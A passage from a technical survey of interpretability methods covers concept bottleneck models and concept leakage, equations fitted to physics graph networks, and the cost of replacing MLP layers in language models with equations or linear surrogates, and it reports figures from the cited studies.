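| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Eight medical concepts nearly matched the original on HAM10000, but 170 general visual concepts fell 18 points short on CIFAR-100.

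The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy but makes the model harder to read. If the original classifier is linear, R can equal the original weights minus the concept part, which makes the hybrid identical to the original whatever the concepts are. High accuracy with a residual is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good. In practice, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged.

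They also measured how well people could still correct the model by editing its concept weights once the residual was added. In ten tests, training images contained a misleading cue, such as a dog beside every table. Deleting the weight from "dog" to "table" and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual and 5.8 points with it, because predictions could still depend on the dog through the residual. In a similar set of tests, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were almost equal (9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it).

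Another compromise is to send some inputs to a readable model and the rest to an opaque one. Suppose the readable model takes 70 percent of inputs and gets 95 percent of them right, and the opaque network gets 85 percent of the others right. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92 percent. The explanation is complete for 70 percent of inputs and absent for the rest, whereas a residual makes every explanation partial. The routing rule must also be readable, because it is part of each decision. A rule that sends every input to the opaque network loses no accuracy but explains nothing, so accuracy means little without the share of inputs that the readable model handles.

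### Concept leakage

Even without a residual, a concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest, which is called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

The scores of 3.5 and −0.5 above show how easily this can happen. Their sum and difference are the original features, 3 and 4. A classifier trained on the scores can undo the projection and use the features as before, whatever the two directions are called. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random projections are almost always enough to recover them exactly. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with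 named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

One common measure of leakage, used in *CBM-Bench* (2026), compares a predicted concept ĉ with its true value c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] ÷ H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true value of "curved beak" removes 20 percent of the uncertainty about a bird's species and the predicted score removes 30 percent, the leakage is 0.1. The measure misses information that affects the label prediction without passing through the concept scores. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had the lowest leakage, 0.0017 against 0.05 to 0.11 for three others, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

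In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy its concepts can account for. Classifiers trained on human annotations of 112 concepts in each bird photograph identified at most 37.5 percent of the birds. A concept bottleneck model trained on the same annotations reached 58.2 percent. A new linear classifier that received only that model's concept scores reached 57.2 percent, so the scores contained nearly all of the extra information.

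A concept embedding model, which keeps a vector as well as a score for each concept, reached 67.5 percent accuracy, but only 52.2 percent using the scores alone. The rest came from the vectors, which a person reading the scores would not see. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5 percent as a strict upper limit, because a single annotator labelled each image, with some mistakes, and a graded score can record real visual detail that a yes-or-no label loses.

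### How well the remedies work

An obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no. In the bottleneck model trained on per-image annotations, rounding lowered the accuracy of predictions based on the scores from 57.2 to 52.1 percent. But most work on CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels, so the pattern of yeses and noes can itself identify the species. With those labels, rounding made almost no difference (69.0 to 68.5 percent).

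Restricting how much of the image each score can depend on had a larger effect. With a standard ResNet-50, whose features depend on most or all of the image, classification from the concept scores was 72 percent accurate. When Saralajew and colleagues used a network whose features each depend on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, that accuracy fell to 43 percent, close to the accuracy obtained from the human annotations. Accuracy on the concepts themselves fell from 95.8 to 90.4 percent. This remedy changes the feature extractor, so a researcher who replaces only the last layer of an existing network cannot use it.

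Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a fixed, correct rule from concepts to classes, which cannot use leaked information. On synthetic images of 36 kinds of object, the trained classifier's accuracy was always at or near 100 percent. The fixed rule was also 100 percent accurate when the concept directions came from images like those in the task, but only 21 percent accurate when they came from visually different images. When an automatic object detector supplied the concept labels, the rule's accuracy was 4 percent, barely above chance. In the last two cases the concept scores did not reliably track their concepts, and the trained classifier's accuracy had not revealed this.

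The fixed rule needs a task in which the concepts fully determine the class. A check that works for more tasks is to train a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images, which requires no concept labels for the task. The easier it was to tell them apart, the worse the concept scores did on the task, with a correlation above 0.9. Random mistakes in the labels mattered little, since the fixed rule still scored 98 percent with a quarter of them wrong.

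Other recent work concentrates on accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* trains the concept-to-class layer with guidance from an opaque model, so that it needs no unnamed neurons. *AnyBottle* (2026) matches its opaque teacher on most of six image datasets with a small set of selected concepts. The accuracy gap of 2022 has therefore narrowed greatly. But random directions can also give high accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that each score measures the concept it is named after.

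Removing every leak may not be desirable either. When the list of concepts is incomplete, the model may need the leaked information to do the task, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing a bypass can substantially reduce performance. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is benign, but argue that researchers should find its source before crediting the concepts.

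### Bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer just before the last layer of a text classifier and retrains the whole model. The model's accuracy on four datasets stayed within 0.6 points of an ordinary classifier's. The method sets a concept's target score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a class other than the correct one. This step raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it also puts information about the correct class into the concept labels, which risks leakage.

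Generating text takes far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so Sun and colleagues added unnamed neurons beside the concept layer in Llama 3 8B. To stop these neurons from duplicating the concepts, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in them and trained the neurons to make the classifier fail. They then turned up one concept at a time and checked whether the generated text matched it. For news topics, the text matched 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent without this training. The text became much less fluent on one of four datasets and slightly less fluent on the others.

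Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, was trained with a concept layer from the start. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes a final state made up of about 33,000 concepts that the model was trained to recognise from labels, about 100,000 that it discovered without labels, and a residual. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the concept module supplies over 84 percent of the contribution to each token. That figure appears to include the discovered concepts, whose meaning somebody still has to work out. The concept layer did not replace anything, so there is no original network for it to be faithful to.

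A bottleneck could also go earlier. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, come closest to testing its position. In a six-layer text encoder, they placed one bottleneck between layers 5 and 6, and in a second version added another between layers 4 and 5. Each bottleneck projected the 384-number activations onto 100 concepts and back. They then retrained the later layers to imitate the original. With task-independent concepts, accuracy on Yelp reviews was 90.8 percent originally, 90.4 percent with one bottleneck and 90.5 percent with two, while agreement with the original was 94.3 and 93.2 percent respectively. Those figures use a newly trained classifier. With the original classifier, one bottleneck lowered accuracy to 87.7 percent, so training a new classifier had hidden a loss of about three points. The experiment didn't compare an early bottleneck with a late one, so it provides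 little evidence about which position is best.

A bottleneck placed earlier in a transformer also has to block the residual stream. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024), which uses the second of three encoder layers as its bottleneck, warns that any concept can bypass the bottleneck through a residual connection around it.

### What the final weights explain

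With a linear final layer and no residual, each class score is a weighted sum of the features (or concept scores) plus a constant. If a feature has the value 1.5 and a weight of 2, it contributes 3 to the score, and setting it to zero lowers the score by 3. This calculation is exact for every input, but it describes only the hybrid, because the original layer had different weights.

The weights don't show how the network computed the 1.5. Saralajew and colleagues could trace each concept score in the bird model restricted to small patches back to the patch that produced it. When all images of a species shared the same labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, but blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's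 concepts by only 0.135. The final layer of such a model can show exactly how much "striped wing" contributed to an answer, even if the "striped wing" score hardly depends on the wing.

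## Replacing one function of a physics network with an equation

Replacing the final layer leaves the features that feed it unexplained. Some networks that model physical systems allow a cut at the input end instead, around a function that takes known quantities such as mass and distance. If an equation can replace that function, every variable in the equation already has a meaning.

### Searching for a formula

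Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression fixes the formula's form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, using operations the researcher permits, such as addition and multiplication. PySR, an open-source program for this, starts with populations of formulas. It repeatedly selects the better ones, alters a term or swaps parts between two formulas, and adjusts the constants. It returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, where complexity is roughly the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula.

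To choose from that list, PySR scores each formula against the next simpler one:

score = ln(simpler formula's loss ÷ this formula's loss) ÷ increase in complexity

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which introduces software for replacing parts of networks with equations, lists formulas of complexity 16, 18 and 20 with losses of 0.0260, 0.0128 and 0.0125. PySR scores the step from 16 to 18 at 0.35 and the step from 18 to 20 at only 0.01, so it chooses the formula of complexity 18. PySR therefore does not always choose the formula that fits the data best.

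The search becomes impractical with many variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) ran a similar program directly on simulated data for six particles attracting one another. The resulting formula for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted poorly and omitted that particle's own position.

### Cutting at the message function

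Cranmer and colleagues made the search manageable by first training a graph network, which treats each particle as a node linked to the others. The network computes motion in three steps:

1. A small network, the message function, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages sent to each particle.
3. A second small network, the node function, takes the particle's own properties and this sum, and predicts the particle's acceleration.

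As a formula:

accelerationᵢ = node(particleᵢ, Σⱼ message(particleᵢ, particleⱼ))

The network has the same structure as Newtonian mechanics, in which particles exert forces on each other in pairs, and each particle's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass. The researchers train the network on accelerations only, not forces.

The segment to replace is the message function. It uses the same weights for every pair of particles, so one equation can replace it throughout the network. Its recorded inputs and outputs also involve only a few variables, no matter how many particles there are.

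If each of the two functions has N candidate formulas, searching for both at once means testing N² combinations, while fitting them separately means testing only 2N formulas. With a billion candidates per function and a million tests per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches 33 minutes. The trained network makes the separate searches possible by supplying the messages, which are absent from the original data.

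The messages also have to be compact. Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network on four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the main message components that the true forces explain.

| Version | Limit on the messages | Prediction error, 2D springs | R², 2D springs | Laws recovered, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (100 numbers) | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0 |
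| Bottleneck | As many numbers as the space has dimensions | 0.046 | 1.00 | 8 |
| L1 | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 0.045 | 1.00 | 6 |
| KL | 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty on the information they carry | 1.7 | 0.88 | 4 |

On the springs, the first three versions predicted motion about equally well, but the standard version's messages bore almost no resemblance to the forces.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with electric charges, springs, and forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r², where r is distance. They added a version that gradually removes the message components that vary least. This version recovered the correct form of all four laws, though one component had a small extra constant and another lacked one direction. Symbolic regression on the raw data failed to recover the laws.

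### What the equation leaves undetermined

Even a successful search recovers the forces only up to a linear transformation. To see why, ignore mass and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the node function has to turn the message e₁ into the force f₁. With two neighbours, it has to satisfy

node(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = node(e₁) + node(e₂)

The node function is therefore linear in the messages. If the messages have as many components as the forces, the function is also invertible, so each message is a linear transformation of the corresponding force.

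For springs in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues found a message component that simplifies to roughly

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. The true force is proportional to (Δx, Δy)(1 − 1/r). The equation has the right dependence on distance, but it mixes the horizontal and vertical parts in proportions that depend on the training run. The node function undoes the mixing, so the message equation alone does not give the force's direction or strength.

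The division by the receiving particle's mass can also fall on either side of the cut. Tan and colleagues found this mass missing from their equations for the 1/r and 1/r² laws. A force of m₁m₂/r² on a particle of mass m₁ produces an acceleration of m₂/r². The message function can output the force, which the node function then divides by m₁, or it can output the acceleration directly, and the predictions are the same either way.

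### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method where nobody knew the right answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each halo. They trained a graph network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. Only one of its 100 message components varied appreciably, so they needed one equation for the messages and one for the node function:

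eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) ÷ (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

excess densityᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ ÷ (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are constants that the researchers refitted to the data. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the mass within a fixed radius. Like the hand-designed formula, it in effect counts nearby halos and ignores distant ones, because the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so doubling the distance multiplies that term by more than a million.

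The researchers then repeated the process without the densest 20 percent of halos and obtained an equation of the same form. The average errors were:

| Model | Halos used in training | Withheld dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Equation | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The equation was less accurate than the network on familiar halos and more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

### The Lorenz experiment

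Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal in a network with a different structure. The Lorenz system consists of three equations for how three quantities change over time:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = x(28 − z) − y

z′ = xy − 2.7z

The system is chaotic, so small errors grow rapidly. The researchers simulated one long trajectory and used a random linear map to turn each set of three values into ten. This imitates an experiment that records more measurements than the system has independent quantities.

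Their network had a linear encoder that reduced the ten numbers to three, a small nonlinear network that predicted how those three would change, and a linear decoder that converted the result back to ten. After training, they replaced the middle network with three equations from PySR. They also made a fine-tuned version by retraining the encoder with the equations fixed. The decoder is calculated from the encoder, so it changed too. The mean squared errors in the predicted rates of change were:

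| Model | First half of the trajectory (training) | Second half (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Equations | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| Equations, encoder retrained | 12.5 | 12.7 |

All these errors are below 0.2 percent of the variance, though the equations' error is nearly twice the network's. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, both versions with equations had substantially lower prediction error than the network. The test on the second half did not show this because its data came from the same trajectory as the training data.

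Tan and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to its one trajectory and learned piecewise rules that did not generalise. Restricting PySR to addition, subtraction and multiplication probably helped the equations too, because it made every candidate a polynomial, like the true equations. The network was piecewise linear, and such functions extend in straight lines beyond their training data.

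The discovered equations reproduce the two-lobed shape of Lorenz trajectories, but they are not the Lorenz equations in other coordinates. Two of the three contain products of three variables, while the Lorenz equations have products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates cannot raise that number. The extra terms must come from errors in the network or in the search.

### Describing the system or describing the network

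An equation fitted to a network can support a claim about the world, that the physical system follows this law, or a claim about the network, that this module computes this function. The two claims come apart when the equation is more accurate than the network:

equation − truth = (equation − network) + (network − truth)

If the equation matched the network exactly, the first bracket would be zero and the equation would make all the network's errors, including those on the dense halos. It can be more accurate than the network only where their outputs differ. On the withheld halos, the network's average error was 0.142 and the equation's was 0.089, so their outputs differed by at least 0.053 on average.

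The Lorenz equations' success on new trajectories is evidence that they describe the Lorenz system better than the network does. But if the network relies on piecewise rules, the smooth equations leave out part of its mechanism. A test of whether the equations describe the network would compare their outputs with the network's, including on inputs where the network is wrong.

### Retraining around a fixed equation

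Retraining the rest of the network can widen this gap. In the Lorenz case, retraining reduced the error without changing the equations, but it changed the three quantities they apply to. The encoder is linear and has only 33 trainable parameters, which limits how much it can compensate for a poor equation.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of data for the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, and the network had to learn both the force and the masses. Symbolic regression on the message function gave Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the orbits better than the network did. The researchers then fixed this equation in place and relearned the masses, which they could check independently. The average error in the masses fell from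 9.1 to 1.6 percent. This supports the equation as a law of the solar system, but it is little evidence about the original network, which had worked with the less accurate masses.

The more of a network that remains trainable after a block is replaced, the more retraining can mask the replacement's errors. In *Accelerating Graph-based Tracking Tasks with Symbolic Regression*, Soybelman, Schiavi and colleagues (2024) replaced the three blocks of a particle-tracking network one at a time, retraining the remaining blocks after each step. The share of genuine particle signals that the network kept fell from 96.3 percent to 94.8, 92.7 and then 85.5 percent. The largest drop came with the last block, when there was nothing left to retrain. That block may have been the hardest to replace, but retraining may also have masked losses from the first two. In *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov–Arnold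 Networks for Delay Prediction*, Marouani, Singh and colleagues (2025) also worked block by block, choosing each equation by how well the full model predicted with it in place.

### Confining one function to one module

A network can predict accurately without containing the law a researcher is looking for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the regression gave Newton's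 law every time.

This regression used the outputs of the whole fine-tuned transformer, not just one module. It shows that the transformer did not apply Newton's law when fine-tuned on a task that required it, but it cannot rule out that some part of the transformer calculates force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a change in design could make a transformer represent forces internally. They used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. When the transformer received only the two most recent positions, a linear readout of its activations recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the readout recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The version with 100 positions predicted better, although it represented the force less precisely.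 These readouts show that the information is present in the activations, but they don't establish that the transformer uses it.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the architecture has to confine a function to one module before anyone replaces that module with an equation. Otherwise, training can spread the function over several components, and an equation for one of them describes only part of it. In the graph network, only the message function receives the individual properties of two particles together, so it has to compute the interaction between them. In the Lorenz network, the encoder and decoder are linear, so the part between them has to contain all the nonlinear dynamics. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies the same principle to finding equations that govern change across space and time, limiting each message to one or two numbers.

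Researchers have to impose these restrictions before or during training. In an already trained language model, where Tan and colleagues also tried equations, layer boundaries may not match the boundaries between functions.

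## How the cost of replacement changes with depth

Tan and colleagues replaced each of the 28 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with equations, one layer at a time. They used the same method for every layer, so only the position of the cut changed. Depending on the layer, the damage ranged from barely noticeable to total.

### Equations for 28 MLP layers

An MLP layer in this model takes in 1,536 numbers per token and returns 1,536, which is far too many for symbolic regression. Tan and colleagues therefore compressed the inputs and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 32 directions for the input and 8 for the output, and fitted one equation to each output direction using 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. As a control, they kept the compression but ran the original MLP layer instead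 of the equations.

The damage is measured in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unaltered model scored 10.62 on the validation text. The table numbers layers from 0, and its last column gives the equations' results as added loss.

| Layer | Added perplexity, compression only | Added perplexity, equations | Added loss, equations |
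|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 106.7 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 1,981.7 | 5.23 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| 9 to 18 | 0.42 to 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.59 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 19 to 26 | 0.64 to 1.23 | 0.64 to 1.26 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 27 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 0.47 |

The difference between layers looks larger in perplexity than in loss. Replacing layer 1 increased perplexity about 4,500 times as much as replacing layer 15, which had the smallest effect, and increased loss about 130 times as much.

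Replacing layers 0 and 1 failed for different reasons. At layer 0, compression alone added 89.6, so most of the increase came from restricting the layer to 32 inputs and 8 outputs. At layer 1, compression added only 4.8, and the equations accounted for nearly all the rest. From layer 2 onwards, replacing the layer with equations added about as much as compression alone, and at layer 13 it added less (0.46 against 0.67). This can happen because the control gives the original layer inputs rebuilt from 32 directions, which are unlike the inputs it was trained on. The difference between the two columns is therefore only a rough measure of the equations' own error.

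The recipe may also favour the middle of the network. Tan and colleagues chose the numbers 32 and 8 by testing compression on layers 7, 14 and 21, all of which turned out to be easy to replace. Different numbers might have suited layer 0 better.

Even a successful replacement in Qwen2.5 is hard to interpret, because the variables in its equations are principal components rather than the masses and distances used in the physics networks. Somebody would still have to work out what each component means.

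### Linear surrogates in other models

A search for equations can miss a good one. A linear surrogate, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant, avoids this problem because an exact formula gives the best fit to a given set of data. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted one to every MLP layer of three 12-layer language models. The table gives some of the results, where R² is one minus the FVU.

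| Model | Layer | R² | Added perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m | 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m | 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m | 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama-160m | 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m | 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

A surrogate's local error poorly predicted how much it raised the model's perplexity. In llama-160m, the surrogate for layer 0 explained 96 percent of the variance and added 76 to the perplexity, while the one for layer 1 explained 47 percent and added 19. This is partly because a few directions with very large variance can dominate R². In layer 2 of GPT-2, the linear surrogate explained 99.6 percent of the total variance but only 16 percent for the median output dimension, because almost all the variance lay along a single direction.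 A surrogate can get a high R² by reproducing such a direction, even if it fails to reproduce what later layers use.

Peter Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, ran a similar test on six models and measured the increase in perplexity. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was less than 4 percent for each of layers 7 to 15, but 513 percent for layer 0. Among the layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, the last had the largest increase, at 12.3 percent. GPT-2 Large had no critical layer, since the increase was 1.8 percent for layer 0 and at most 3.7 percent for any of its 36 layers. Among the layers sampled in Pythia-410M, layer 6, a quarter of the way up, had the largest increase.

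The numbers for a single layer can also depend on details of the fit. Whipp and Balogh both tested Pythia-160M on Wikipedia text. At layer 2, the linear surrogate added similar amounts of perplexity, 56 points in one study and about 53 in the other, but at layer 0 it added 52 and about 8, respectively.

Middle layers are often easy to replace and one layer near the start or end of the network is often hard, but neither pattern always holds. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same depth, width and activation function, yet the difficulty of replacing a layer varies with depth very differently in the two models, so the pattern depends on the particular trained network.

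### Why the first and last layers can be hard

Replacing early or late layers did little damage in GPT-2 Large, even though, as in other models, early errors have more layers in which to grow and late errors have fewer layers left to correct them.

The first layers may also compute something different from the rest. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) replaced one block of GPT-2 Medium with a copy of another. In the worse direction of copying, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.036 between layers 4 and 5, and 2.60 between layers 0 and 1. The layers have the same architecture, so the difference comes from what they learned, although a copied block also receives inputs from a depth it wasn't trained at.

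One specific job of the early and late layers is to create and then remove massive activations. These are values in a few entries of the residual stream, at a few tokens, that can be several orders of magnitude larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through models from the Llama and Qwen families:

1. One or two early blocks, mainly MLP layers, write the extreme values into the stream.
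2. The values stay there through the middle layers, whose own contributions to those entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
3. One or a few late blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

In Llama 2 7B, an MLP layer that creates these values behaves roughly like a squaring function. For an input vector h, the output in an affected entry is about

λ(s·h)²

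where s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce a square over a wide range. A surrogate for a late layer has a different difficulty, because it has to cancel a huge number precisely. For example, if an entry holds 1,000 and the surrogate subtracts 980, it leaves an error of 20 in a place where ordinary values may be near 1.

The rest of the network uses these values. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that deleting the first MLP layer's output at a single token, the start-of-text marker, removed the massive activations from Llama 3 8B. The deletion also removed attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to put most of their weight on one token. A surrogate that gets one token wrong at one early layer can therefore change attention throughout the model.

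This could explain the failure at layer 1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the massive activations arise at the first token of each passage, and Tan and colleagues split their training text into the same 1,048-token chunks that they used to measure perplexity, a random sample of 6,000 tokens would include only about six first tokens. The equations would then have been fitted to almost no examples of the massive activations, whereas the compression-only control still ran the original layer. This explanation is a guess, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not list the 1.5B model. In Qwen2.5 7B, MLP layers 3 and 4 create the extreme values, but replacing layers 3 and 4 in the 1.5B model did little damage.

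### Simple layers and idle layers

If a layer computes something simple, a surrogate can replace it with little loss in performance and may be a good explanation of the layer. The loss can also be small because the network barely depends on the layer, in which case almost any surrogate would have worked.

Tan and colleagues compared replacing layer 15 with equations to deleting it. On the test text, where the unaltered model had a perplexity of 10.79, the equations raised perplexity by 0.444 and deletion raised it by 0.565. In terms of loss, the equations recovered only about a fifth of the damage from deletion. Replacing layer 15 did little damage mainly because the model performed almost as well without it.

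They ran this deletion control only on the ten layers whose replacement raised perplexity least, so the results for layers 0, 1 and 27 are harder to interpret. If deleting layer 0 raised perplexity by 5,000, equations that raised it by 107 would have captured most of what the layer contributes, but if deletion raised it by only 110, they would have captured almost nothing.

Whipp found a clearer case of a bad surrogate that did little harm. In two layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the best linear surrogate explained only 4 to 7 percent of the output variance. Replacing either layer added between 2.9 and 5.1 to a perplexity of 19.8. A surrogate that explains so little variance is close to a constant, so the small increase in perplexity cannot mean that either layer is nearly linear.

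How much a layer matters can also depend on the input. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, set MLP outputs to zero in Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that processes images and text together. The task was to locate liver lesions in CT scans, and the loss on the correct answers was 0.653 before any change.

| Tokens at which MLP output was zero | Layers | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 to 6 | +0.621 |
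| Image | 10 to 12 | +0.082 |
| Image | 19 to 21 | +0.044 |
| Image | 28 to 30 | −0.045 |
| Image | 40 to 42 | +0.377 |
| Text | 19 to 21 | +0.678 |

At image tokens, removing early or late layers does more damage than removing middle ones, as usual. But removing layers 19 to 21, which had little effect at image tokens, had about 15 times as much effect at text tokens. A surrogate for these layers tested only on image tokens could have looked excellent while missing most of what they do. The evidence covers one task, and Lee removed the layers without replacing them.

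Gradients would have been misleading about the same layers. The backward pass from layer 21 to layer 11 amplified a typical gradient about 21 times, and blocking the path through the MLP layers at image tokens in layers 19 to 21 reduced this to about 7 times. That reduction suggests the path is important, but deleting the path raised the loss by only 0.044. The gradient was a poor guide because deletion is too large a change for a derivative to predict.

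The effect of replacement can be just as uneven in ordinary text. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that a linear surrogate raised the loss by 0.003 at the median token and by 0.45 or more at the worst 5 percent of tokens. The words with the largest increases in one set of Wikipedia articles did not reliably have the largest increases in another, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.04. A layer can therefore show a low average increase in loss and still be essential on rare occasions, which may be the ones a researcher wants to explain.

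### Replacing several MLP layers

The loss added by deleting a layer also stays low only while the other layers are in place. Tan and colleagues replaced up to ten layers together, starting with those that added the least loss and using the equations they had already fitted to each layer separately. All ten were between layers 9 and 18. The table shows the added perplexity, and its last column shows how much of the loss added by deletion the equations recovered.

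| Layers replaced | Equations | Compression only | Layers deleted | Loss recovered by equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 21% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 30% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 25% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 34% |

Replacing all ten layers together raised the loss by 1.04, whereas the increases from replacing each layer alone add up to only about 0.45. Deletion shows the same pattern. Removing layer 15 alone raised the loss by 0.05, and removing ten layers raised it by 1.57, about three times the total if each layer had added 0.05. Either the middle layers partly compensate for one another, or the remaining layers work less well as their inputs drift further from normal, or both.

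With seven or more layers altered, compression alone did more damage than deletion, even though it kept the original MLP layers running. Those layers received increasingly distorted inputs, and their outputs were evidently more harmful than no output at all. The equations did less damage. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression, not the equations, limits quality at most points they tested. That fits the results with a few layers altered, but not the large gap at ten layers.

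Balogh found similar growth with linear surrogates. Replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by at most 2.5 percent. Twelve increases of that size would compound to about 34 percent, but replacing all twelve layers at once raised perplexity by 246 percent. When he replaced them one at a time and briefly retrained the rest of the network after each step, perplexity was no higher after the first five replacements and 72 percent higher after all twelve.

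Retraining complicates that comparison, because it can improve the model for reasons unrelated to the surrogates. After the first replacement and 50 training steps, perplexity was 8.8 percent below the original's. In a longer run with four linear layers, perplexity fell by 13.5 percent, but the same amount of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8 percent. This weakens Balogh's interpretation of such gains as a sign that the original MLP layers were harmful. A version that could switch between the linear map and the original layer lowered perplexity the most, by 17.3 percent, but it still contained the original layers.

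Whipp used a similar control on a single layer. Replacing layer 1 of GPT-2 with a linear map trained on Wikipedia text lowered perplexity by 6.9 points from the unaltered model's 64. Giving the original layer the same training lowered it by 20.7 points. The apparent improvement came from the training on Wikipedia, and the linear map benefited less from it than the original layer did.

### Attention layers in vision transformers

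A surrogate for an attention layer has to move information between positions, so its difficulty may vary with depth in another way. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (Ren, Collins et al., 2026) tested this on DeiT, a family of image classifiers with 12 transformer layers, by replacing attention in groups of three layers with either Mamba or an LSTM. Both are sequence models that read the image patches one after another and carry a summary forward, whereas attention compares all pairs of patches. These surrogates are simpler in structure but no easier to interpret, so the experiment provides evidence about the effect of depth but not about interpretability.

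For each group, the researchers trained the new modules for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and left the rest of the network fixed. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

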